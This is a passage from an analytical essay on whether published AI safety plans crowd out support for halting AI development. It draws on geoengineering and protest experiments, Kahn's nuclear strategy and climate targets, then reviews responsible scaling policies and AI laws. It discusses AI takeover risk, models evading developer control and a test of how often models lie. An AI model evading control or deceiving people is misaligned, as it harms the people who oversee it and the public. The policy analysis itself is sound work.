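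Some experiments have found that support for the stronger measure rises. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote in a referendum on a carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Support was 65.5% among people who had read nothing about geoengineering and 68.7% among people who had. That difference could easily be chance. It became statistically significant, at 3.5 points, only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how well people thought the tax would work. Those who read about geoengineering gave that opinion afterward, so the text may have influenced it. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) criticize adjustments of this kind because they can bias the result.

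Antoan and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on 2,509 Americans. Some participants read about geoengineering, some about the need to cut emissions, some about both and some about neither. Support for eight climate policies was slightly higher in the first three groups than in the last, but none of the differences was significant. Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner likewise found little effect in either direction among about 340,000 people on Facebook, except when the messages or the people delivering them were extreme.

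*In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) tested whether learning about climate engineering made people less committed to cutting emissions. Two later accounts of its result differ, but neither supports the theory of crowding out. Antoan and colleagues count it among the studies with no significant effect, while Cherry (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, lists it with those in which efforts tended to rise.

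Support for the stronger measure can rise because a drastic remedy suggests a serious danger. People who learn that scientists are considering spraying sulfuric acid into the stratosphere may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought, or may want to cut emissions so that nobody tries it. Antoan and colleagues found evidence of both reactions. Their geoengineering text made people more likely to expect that failing to cut emissions would lead to harmful, unproven technology, and less likely to believe that technology alone could solve the problem.

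If this explanation is right, a remedy that sounds safe and sufficient should have the opposite effect, and some evidence suggests it does. In a 2019 experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and others, a glowing description of geoengineering, which suggested people wouldn't have to do much more, reduced support for cutting emissions, but a more moderate description did not. A 2017 study found that learning about carbon dioxide removal, which sounds gentler than dimming the sun, could reduce support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. A later experiment found no such effect when it compared people who read about carbon removal with people who read about climate change in general.

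Group games, in which players decide how much to spend on preventing a shared loss, give similar results. In Cherry's 2022 game, players invested more in cutting emissions when they also had the option of geoengineering. *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) reports a later game that varied how well geoengineering worked. Players again generally cooperated more when geoengineering was available, but they cut emissions less as it became more effective and more certain.

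*AI 2040* is more like geoengineering than the energy nudge, because its measures are drastic enough to suggest that the danger is grave. A list of monitoring and security measures for a company is more like the nudge, because it sounds sensible and demands no visible sacrifice. Plan C could resemble either, depending on whether readers see its warning about takeover.

If safety researchers found a much better plan, it would probably draw more people away from supporting a halt, just as better geoengineering reduced the players' efforts. But losing each of those people would do less harm, because the plan they settled for would leave less danger. If a plan's residual risk fell from 20% to 10%, while racing stayed at 45% and a halt at 5%, the break-even ratio would rise from 1.67 to 7. Publishing a plan is therefore most likely to do more harm than good when the plan sounds reassuring but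 reduces risk only slightly.

### When campaigners ask for more

Halt advocates may also affect how much support plan authors receive. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have studied whether it helps or harms the moderates. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, on the animal rights and climate movements. A moderate group won more support when the movement also contained a radical one. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

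A survey about real protests, published in 2024, found something similar. In November 2022 the campaign group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. The researchers couldn't randomly assign who heard about the protests, so something else may have caused the change, but it took place within two weeks.

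Moderates may gain support at the radicals' expense. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read made-up newspaper articles about protests. In the first experiment, on a British university's cuts to sustainable catering (485 participants), the presence of a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, on American opposition to fracking (455 participants), it lowered support for the radicals instead. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across six experiments that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause itself.

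These findings are awkward for halt advocates, because their own campaign and crowding out would both increase support for Plan A. Whether that is good depends again on where the new supporters come from. If the campaign mostly wins over to Plan A people who would have let companies race, it increases *a* in the break-even formula, and halt advocates and Plan A's supporters could together lower the total risk even as support for a halt falls.

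However, Simpson and his colleagues found that radical tactics, such as destroying property, benefited moderates, but a radical agenda did not. MIRI's researchers have a radical agenda, but they pursue it by writing papers and drafting treaties. On this evidence, their campaign should do little to improve Plan A's image, and it also shouldn't provoke the backlash that disruptive protests can.

### Would specialists and officials react the same way?

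Most of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a questionnaire. The people who read AI safety plans in full are mostly researchers, company staff and officials, who know more and have more at stake.

Hagmann and his colleagues sought an expert audience by recruiting 641 graduates of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, over half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy. When these graduates considered the nudge first, their support for a carbon tax fell from 76% to 59%, about as much as other people's did, so training in policy evidently gave little protection. But they weren't climate specialists, and on average they rated the nudge slightly more effective than the tax. A safety researcher who has studied Greenblatt's risk estimates is much less likely to mistake Plan D for a solution.

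Company staff could lose more from the stronger measure than the graduates could. A $40 carbon tax would raise a graduate's bills, whereas a halt could end an AI researcher's project and wipe out much of the value of her shares. Offering a partial measure therefore seems likely to reduce support for the stronger one more among staff. The first experiment to test whether larger losses increase this effect found that support for the tax fell by about 8 points whether or not the description stressed its costs. But because those costs were small, the result is weak evidence about someone whose career depends on the outcome.

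Crowding out could change what researchers work on without changing their opinions. In five experiments from 2023 described by Ghasemi and colleagues, participants first saw measures aimed at either individuals or whole systems, then suggested policies of their own. Those who had seen individual measures suggested more measures of that kind. Similarly, a researcher who reads several plans for companies might spend the next year designing another way to monitor models instead of working on how to verify a treaty. She might support a halt as much as ever, so the lost work wouldn't show up in a survey of her views. Greenblatt openly advises most researchers to concentrate on Plans C and D, so some diversion of effort is intended for this audience.

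Officials also act on their guesses about how the public will react. In a 2022 game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo discuss, some players were citizens facing a climate disaster and others were policymakers who could make geoengineering available. The citizens didn't reduce their efforts when the technology was available, but the policymakers partly expected them to, and this discouraged the policymakers from using it. An official who shares the halt advocates' fear could make the same mistake with Plan A, shelving it to protect public support for a halt even though the plan wouldn't have reduced that support.

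## Have published plans changed what counts as acceptable in other fields?

Experiments follow people for minutes or weeks, which is too short to show how governments change their view of a danger over years. Two older disputes have run for decades. In the 1960s, critics accused the strategist Herman Kahn of making nuclear war respectable by describing how a country could survive one. More recently, some climate scientists have accused modellers of making slow emissions cuts respectable by assuming that later generations will remove the carbon dioxide from the air.

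### The survivable war

Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Many people in the 1950s assumed that a full-scale nuclear war would end civilisation. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he reported that he and his RAND colleagues had studied the question and seriously doubted that it would. They expected a catastrophe that was in some ways unprecedented, but limited. He made the case at length in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which sold 30,000 copies in hardcover, according to WordDisk's article on the book.

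The book's most notorious table is titled "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". It runs from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead (most of the American population at the time) and a century of recovery. Kahn thought that preparation could move the country from one row to another, but that people who saw every row as the end of the world would never prepare. By his figures, a shelter programme that cut deaths from 40 million to 20 million would also cut recovery from twenty years to ten. Greenblatt reasons the same way when he compares a 75% risk of takeover with a 7% risk.

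Kahn also had a motive that AI plan writers don't share. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), he distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from using strategic threats to deter other very provocative acts, such as an invasion of Western Europe. The second kind of threat works only if the enemy believes Americans would risk nuclear war over another country's territory, and shelters would make that easier to believe. So Kahn was partly seeking a greater willingness to accept casualties.

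Kahn asked people how many American deaths they would accept to honour the promise to defend Europe. He wrote that they usually began by insisting that fear of a Soviet counterblow would never deter the United States from its obligations. A few minutes of discussion changed that attitude, and after about fifteen minutes most answers fell between 10 and 60 million, clustering toward the top. Although this sounds much like what halt advocates fear, a calm expert talking people into tolerating an appalling number, by his account the conversation led people to set a limit where they had first claimed to have none.

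James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in the magazine in 1961. He accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder", according to *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Newman thought Kahn was explaining how to plan and justify mass killing as though it were ordinary policy.

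Kahn replied to his critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), comparing them to respectable Victorians whose refusal to discuss forced prostitution had helped it continue. When people objected to the icy rationality of strategists like him, he was tempted to ask whether they would prefer a warm, human error. This is a good defence of studying nuclear war, but it doesn't address whether his earlier book made leaders more willing to risk one.

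### What governments did with Kahn's ideas

Kahn may have had little influence even on civil defence, where he made definite proposals and the government soon acted. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million, mainly to identify and stock fallout shelters. Historians usually attribute the request to that summer's Berlin crisis and to Kennedy's rivalry with Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, who was already campaigning for shelters. A presidential committee had also recommended a much larger shelter programme in 1957, three years before Kahn's book. Congress refused most of what Kennedy requested in 1962. Kenneth Rose's history of the episode, *One Nation Underground* (2001), describes how Americans argued furiously about shelters but mostly didn't build them.

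Kahn's effect on strategy is harder to trace because he shared so many ideas with his colleagues. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) credits another RAND strategist, William Kaufmann, with much of the thinking behind Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's 1962 proposal to spare cities in a nuclear war. Within a few years McNamara was instead emphasizing "assured destruction," the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after absorbing a first strike. Kahn had wanted to limit the damage to America, but assured destruction meant largely accepting that both populations would stay exposed. He later described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, and according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), such details lost him most of his audience.

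The hope of surviving a nuclear war persisted into the early 1980s, when a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told a journalist that Americans could come through one if they had enough shovels to dig shelters. Jones had evidently come to think of nuclear war as survivable, but his remark appalled many members of the public. It helped the movement for a nuclear freeze, which brought roughly a million people onto the streets of New York in 1982.

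No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States also refrained against enemies without nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam. She credits a moral taboo that protest movements and non-nuclear governments helped strengthen over the decades. If she is right, the taboo grew stronger while Kahn's book was being widely discussed. Newman's outrage may have contributed, since people maintain a taboo by condemning those who seem to break it.

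However, the taboo may be weaker among the public than the record suggests. In a survey experiment Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, close to 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians when the alternative was an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders can also accept a large risk of war without war breaking out. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. So decades without nuclear war are good evidence that Kahn didn't make nuclear weapons ordinary, but weaker evidence that he left leaders' risk tolerance unchanged.

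### From a rough guess to "the scientific view"

The climate dispute is about a number that did become policy. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus needed a limit on carbon dioxide so that he could calculate the cheapest way to stay below it. He knew of no earlier attempt to suggest one. He reasoned that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years, and provisionally set the limit at a doubling of carbon dioxide. He called the standards "rough guesses" and his way of setting them "deeply unsatisfactory".

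The same paper anticipates the later argument about delay. Nordhaus wrote that if he had underestimated the danger, people could take the carbon dioxide back out of the air by "running combustion in reverse". He also calculated that people would not need to cut emissions until the period centred on 2020, which he thought left a comfortable amount of time for research.

*Three Views of Two Degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) found that the remark about 2°C had little influence on policy for more than a decade. In 1990 an international advisory group proposed 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which it expected the risk of grave damage to rise rapidly. According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), the group also warned that warming above 1°C might cause unpredictable changes and extensive damage to ecosystems. European environment ministers adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, and in 2009 the Copenhagen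 Accord called it "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Countries formally agreed to the limit in Cancun a year later.

No scientific assessment had ever defended 2°C as safe, according to Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016). They describe the target as a political compromise between what seemed achievable and what seemed tolerable, which the public mistook for a scientific finding. Nordhaus was only one of its sources. In *History of the 2°C climate target* (2010), Randalls traces it to several rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s. At some point, people began citing 2°C without its caveats and mostly stopped discussing the lower number in the 1990 report.

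Whether this made governments more tolerant of warming depends on what they would have accepted otherwise. Someone who wanted a 1°C limit now had to argue against an official figure twice as high, while a government that previously had no limit had adopted a stricter position, at least on paper. Jaeger and Jaeger see the number's main value as a focal point that countries can coordinate on even if nothing special happens at exactly 2°C. *2°C* (2011), a working paper from the French institute IDDRI, is more cynical, noting that negotiators could agree on this formulation, which was also the vaguest and least directly binding one. On that account, politicians picked a convenient number from the science rather than being persuaded by it. Knutti and colleagues thought the target was useful for anchoring discussions but ineffective at cutting emissions, since the world was still heading for 3–5°C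 of warming by 2100.

### Cleaning up later

Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide that people emit, so a temperature limit implies a budget for total emissions. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, examined 76 scenarios with a likely chance of staying below 2°C. These left a budget of 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes from 2016, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the rate then. But in many of the scenarios, people would also remove about as much carbon dioxide from the air as the remaining budget allowed them to emit.

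Suppose the carbon budget for 2°C is 800 billion tonnes of CO2. At current emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year, it lasts 20 years. If later generations will remove another 800 billion tonnes, it lasts 40. The limit is still 2°C, but the world can wait much longer before cutting emissions, provided the removal works.

The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate to calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. These models give future costs less weight than present ones. With invented prices and a discount rate of 5% a year, spending $200 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in fifty years counts as 200/1.05<sup>50</sup>, or about $17 today, which makes it cheaper in the model than spending $50 to cut a tonne now. The usual removal method in the scenarios was to grow crops, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide.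 Anderson and Peters noted that this would typically need one to two times the area of India, and that only one large demonstration plant existed. *Ethics of negative emissions* reports that around 87% of scenarios for 2°C and 100% of those for 1.5°C relied on removal.

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how a speculative pathway gained official standing through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In 2007 experts met to choose a standard set of pathways. Only one modelling group had produced the strictest candidate, and even that group doubted that it was technically feasible. Several scientists argued that leaving it out would be a political act, because nobody would then assess that future. A committee checked the logic and calculations, and four groups of modellers reproduced the result, all relying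 on crops and buried carbon. The committee recommended the pathway, while acknowledging that its assumptions would be very challenging to achieve.

Beck and Mahony argue that the pathway made 2°C look feasible, which helped justify the 2015 Paris Agreement. They say it also made overshoot (exceeding a temperature target and coming back down later) "more mainstream and acceptable". The modellers knew their models' weaknesses and tried to explain them, but the explanations often didn't reach the people using the results. This case is much better evidence for the halt advocates than anything in Kahn's story. Experts published a conditional scenario in good faith, an official body endorsed it, and governments took up the conclusion more readily than the conditions. But the pathway also encouraged governments to aim for a stricter target than they might otherwise have thought possible.

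McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) draws mainly on British examples. It argues that each time climate policy fell behind, governments restated the goal in new terms and a new technology was promised that would make it affordable.

| Landmark | How people expressed the goal | Promised technologies | What followed |
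|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas levels | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests | Britain completed only one more nuclear plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power plants | Carbon capture barely got beyond research facilities |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon dioxide concentration | Mainly carbon capture at fossil fuel plants | Negligible deployment |
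| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total carbon budget | Crops for energy, with the carbon buried | Remained largely hypothetical |
| Paris, 2015 | Degrees of warming | More kinds of carbon removal | Unproven when McLaren and Markusson wrote |

McLaren and Markusson think scientists made the promises sincerely, and they don't accuse anyone of plotting delay. They think the delaying effect may have become visible only with hindsight.

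### What the defenders of removal say

Klaus Lackner, an engineer who works on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and several colleagues replied to Anderson and Peters in a letter to *Science* (reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor, 2016). They objected that nobody had shown that faith in carbon removal was to blame for slow emissions cuts. They argued that free riding readily explains the delay, since each country gains by letting the others pay. They added that removal is hardly a gamble, comparing it to throwing a drowning man a life preserver, which may not save him.

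Anderson and Peters replied that this was more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent after promising a rescue with technology that nobody had developed yet. They also pointed out that scenarios without carbon removal include much less fossil fuel use. This supports their claim about the scenarios, but not yet their claim about governments, which don't have to do what a model does when removal is allowed. Even Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), who take the worry seriously in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, concede that it is hard to determine whether the prospect of removal is significantly delaying cuts. The experiments on solar geoengineering don't settle the question either, because they mostly tested the public instead of the officials who use these scenarios.

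Some modellers share part of the critics' concern. Van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues (2017), in *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed*, pointed out that governments were investing little in removal although nearly all the 2°C scenarios relied on it. They warned that without explicit decisions soon, the world would be forced to use it. The low investment suggests that the scenarios had little influence, since governments that were counting on removal would presumably have spent money on it. But a politician looking for an excuse could cite the promise of removal without funding any.

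Another defence is that the models were always meant to be used alongside other methods. *A review of criticisms of integrated assessment models* (2019) concludes that they remain critically important because they can compare many technologies and policies consistently, but that researchers should increasingly supplement them with other methods. This answers the charge that the models are useless, but not the critics' complaint about how politicians use them.

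### A stricter number, and the return of overshoot

Governments can tighten a limit even after they have settled on it. In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and a co-author urged governments to drop the 2°C target, which Victor told National Geographic was "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance". The next year, in Paris, countries adopted a stricter goal, agreeing to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. More than a hundred countries already supported the lower figure, and an expert review for the UN had said it was inadequate to treat warming of up to 2°C as safe. Low-lying island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for years. They evidently hadn't come to see the risk as acceptable because of the 2°C target, and it gave them something definite to campaign against.

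The stricter 1.5°C target depended even more on carbon removal. Without it, Anderson said in the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, meeting the target would mean decarbonising the entire world economy within a decade. Governments accepted the lower limit in principle but planned for more warming, since the pledges they brought to Paris added up to rising emissions until at least 2030.

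Scenarios for meeting the 1.5°C goal included overshoot from the start. *Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal* (Schleussner, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) noted that most of the available low-emission scenarios exceeded 1.5°C at least temporarily. One cause, as Carbon Brief's *How to avoid ‘unfair and risky’ climate change scenarios* explains, is that modellers often look for the cheapest way to hit a target in 2100, whatever the temperature does before then. Limiting peak warming instead would remove that loophole.

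The argument has become more urgent because 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, according to the World Meteorological Organization. The Paris goal concerns the long-term average, so one year doesn't break it, but few scientists now expect the world to stay within it. Some people see overshoot, which means passing 1.5°C and later returning to it, as a realistic plan. Others think it lets governments keep the target while missing it. In 2024, Schleussner and other researchers warned against being too confident that temperatures could come back down, or that the damage would reverse if they did. The International Court of Justice still treated 1.5°C as the primary goal countries had agreed on in a 2025 advisory opinion, so the official limit has stayed strict even though expected warming now exceeds it.

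### How much of this applies to AI?

The closest parallel to carbon removal in AI plans is the hope that AIs will solve the safety problem. Hobbhahn's plan and Plan A both rely on AIs for much of the research. As with carbon removal, the prospect of a future technology makes it look reasonable to go ahead now. If the AIs fail to solve the problem, the world will already have built dangerous AI. This concern applies more strongly to Plan C, where competition gives the company only months to find out whether the research has worked, whereas under Plan A governments can keep waiting as long as their treaty holds.

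AI plans don't have the IPCC's authority, though. Governments set up the IPCC and approve its summaries line by line, while *AI 2040* is the work of six researchers, and governments are free to ignore it. In that respect the researchers are closer to Kahn, who was famous but had no official authority, and whose main recommendation failed. A plan would have more authority if a company adopted it as policy.

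People setting limits on AI risk won't have much of the time or experience that shaped the nuclear taboo and the climate target. The nuclear taboo developed after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did. The climate target tightened as damage became visible, forty years after Nordhaus's first guess. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, and after one it would be too late for people to lower the limit.

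Cause and effect are also hard to separate in both cases. Modellers turned to carbon removal partly because emissions kept rising, so slow cuts and optimistic pathways would have appeared together even if no government had read the scenarios. Kahn wrote about shelters because of the same arms race that led Kennedy to pay for them, and we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without *On Thermonuclear War*. The missing evidence would be something like a cabinet paper in which a minister accepts slower cuts because a pathway allows them. Lackner and his colleagues in effect asked for such a document, and Anderson and Peters answered with more scenarios.

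## Have AI companies and regulators adopted a "good enough" level of risk?

At least one plan by AI safety researchers became company policy. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop a kind of safety framework called the responsible scaling policy and pitch it to AI companies. Karnofsky recounts this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, METR, then called ARC Evals, asked each company to say in advance when it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023.

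If companies and lawmakers take their standard of "good enough" from published harm-reduction plans, we would expect to find a risk figure from those plans, or at least their way of deciding what risk is tolerable, first in company rules and then in law.

### A safety policy without a risk figure

Anthropic's first policy matched levels of model capability with the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at "an acceptable level", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company didn't specify what probability of catastrophe it considered acceptable.

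In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023, posted as simeon_c), Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, argued that these policies got risk management backwards. Campos wrote that in other dangerous industries, a company first decides how likely and how severe an accident it can accept. It then lists what could go wrong and adds precautions until every risk falls below that limit. American reactor designs, for example, have to keep core damage below one expected case in 10,000 years. Anthropic had started instead with the capabilities it would test for, and had called some dangers "unlikely", which Campos pointed out could mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

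Some of the forecasters and researchers Campos consulted put the annual chance of extinction from a model at Anthropic's third safety level above 1%, and as high as 5%. Anthropic switched on its safeguards for that level in May 2025. Extinction hasn't happened since, but it would have been unlikely even if the 5% estimate were right. Campos suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name for a policy that left a 1% risk.

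Campos also objected to what he called the white knight clause in METR's proposal, which let a careful developer continue past its own limits if it believed that less careful rivals posed a greater danger, provided that it told its board, its staff and the authorities. He thought every company would claim to be the careful one. He predicted that companies would lobby for a weak version of these policies, and that policymakers would accept it because it implied that safety and progress didn't conflict.

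Campos wanted companies to publish the kind of numerical limit on acceptable risk that advocates of halting AI development now fear. He thought vague terms such as "unlikely" were more dangerous, because nobody can hold a company to them.

Control AI, a campaign group formed in October 2023, was more hostile. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, it describes the policies as a licence to build ever more powerful models, promoted by companies "despite themselves admitting that AGI has a 10-25% chance of wiping out humanity". *Taking control* (2023) reports the figure as Dario Amodei's estimate for a civilization-scale catastrophe. Control AI attributed one chief executive's estimate to the whole industry and changed catastrophe to extinction. The double-digit figure came from inside a company more than a year before Hobbhahn published his plan, and campaigners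 used it to make the company's policy look reckless.

Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that METR grew out of, defended the policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought a very good one might cut the risk tenfold. But he also thought people could reasonably complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction isn't "responsible". A pessimist, he wrote, might expect a risk above 10% even if every developer adopted a very good policy. He didn't consider voluntary rules a substitute for regulation. He believed a lasting global pause that covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further but be costly and hard to achieve, so he didn't want it to be the only option.

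Karnofsky took a similar line that year. He wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies set themselves. (He is married to Anthropic's president, and disclosed the financial interest.)

Both men included the caveats expected of plan writers, and Christiano also gave figures. Anthropic adopted the proposal's structure but left out the figures.

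### Did the policies displace calls for a pause?

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at MIRI, made the most direct appeal to people who wanted a pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he welcomed their campaigning but complained that it lacked a coherent policy, and offered responsible scaling policies as a concrete first step. Replying to Campos, he made the ratchet argument that putting these policies into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities. He was also inviting pause campaigners to support responsible scaling policies instead, and nobody knows how many did.

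Campaigners had some success at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Control AI takes credit for keeping scaling policies out of the joint statement, and reports that the prime minister refused to use the term even when asked. But days before the summit, the government had published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a guide for companies that included the same idea under a slightly different name, "responsible capability scaling".

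The argument resumed in 2026, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that around 2023, people in AI safety could have told policymakers that progress was already too fast, but most of them worked instead on conditional commitments and the tests that would trigger them. He estimated that this work took about 60% of the field's talent and funding. He considered it largely wasted because, he said, no government had adopted such commitments and the company that came closest regretted it. One reader who had disagreed with him in 2023 now thought Habryka's view had held up better.

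Others found the estimate too high. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, replied that only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined. A commenter then named more than a dozen staff who had been involved in the field for years. Barnes granted that she had overstated her case, but many of those people had been students, grantmakers or policy staff. This answers the charge that METR drained staff from technical research, but it is a weaker reply to Habryka, who thinks a campaign for a slowdown most needs communicators and organisers.

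Karnofsky said there had been little for harm-reduction plans to displace, because he had seen roughly no political appetite for slowing AI immediately. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have sacrificed useful safety research for almost no reduction in risk. Habryka replied that he had never expected a sudden pause. He had in mind measures such as SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for harms, and moratoriums on new data centres, which some members of Congress now support.

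Politicians may have had no interest in a slowdown regardless of what researchers told them, or because the researchers they trusted were asking for something else. The dispute suggests that any crowding out first affected what people worked on. Karnofsky and Christiano still said openly that a global pause would be safer, but they spent their time on the policies.

### What governments wrote down

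In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. In July 2025, the EU published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four dangers, including loss of control. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025.

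| Document | Words that set the standard | Who decides where the line falls | What happens at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks that "would be deemed intolerable" | The company, with input from governments and others | The company promises "not to develop or deploy" the model if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough |
| EU code | Whether systemic risks "are acceptable" | The company, which must justify its criteria to the European Commission | The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
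| SB 53 | A "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe | The legislature defines the catastrophe; the company chooses its own thresholds | The company must follow the framework it has published, but the law contains no general ban on risky releases |

None of the three gives a probability of takeover, such as 10% or 1%. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the size of the harm, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One of the qualifying causes is a model that evades its developer's control. A takeover would far exceed those thresholds, but the law doesn't say how likely it would have to be before a company must hold a model back.

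The EU code requires companies to sort each danger into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. Adding risk estimates is optional, so a company could comply without estimating the chance of losing control.

New York came closer to setting a real limit on risk. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that standard, a court could easily have decided that a 15% risk of AI takeover was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

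The company policies clearly influenced these laws. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Karnofsky thinks governments can much more easily require what companies already do, because the policymakers he has dealt with care enormously about not slowing the industry down. He says that much of the best regulation so far essentially requires companies to have this kind of policy, and that none of it requires ambitious safeguards or a pause.

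Campos's prediction therefore held up fairly well. Lawmakers adopted a version that leaves companies to judge their own risks. But the standard they copied was a procedure that Anthropic and its rivals already followed. If anything anchored lawmakers, it was that existing practice, and a published takeover estimate played no visible part. It is also unclear whether they would otherwise have passed something stricter, since California's governor had vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 the year before.

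### Measuring a model against its rivals

Company frameworks contain a kind of "good enough", but it depends on what competitors do. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had done so, say publicly that it was changing its requirements, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its framework of the same year that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

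The reasoning relies on marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what exists anyway. This often makes sense for misuse. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a particular poison, a second such model adds little risk.

For takeover, the same reasoning can justify a disaster one step at a time. Suppose five companies are about to build superintelligence, and the chance of takeover is 15% if all five go ahead, 14.5% if four do, and zero if none does. Each company can truthfully say that it adds only half a percentage point. All five go ahead, and the world runs a 15% risk that no company had to call acceptable. Halt advocates complain that plan writers compare their plans with a race instead of with safety. Competition alone gives companies enough reason to make the same comparison.

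One company, Elon Musk's xAI, did attach a number to loss of control. Its August 2025 risk management framework set a goal of deploying only models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. That limit is lenient, and a test score is weak evidence about the probability of takeover.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which drops the promise to pause. The old policy had committed the company to reducing its models' risks to "acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. Anthropic now considers that a mistake because, if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. It said this hadn't happened yet, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

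The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. The company itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports with outside review. It concedes that "we cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

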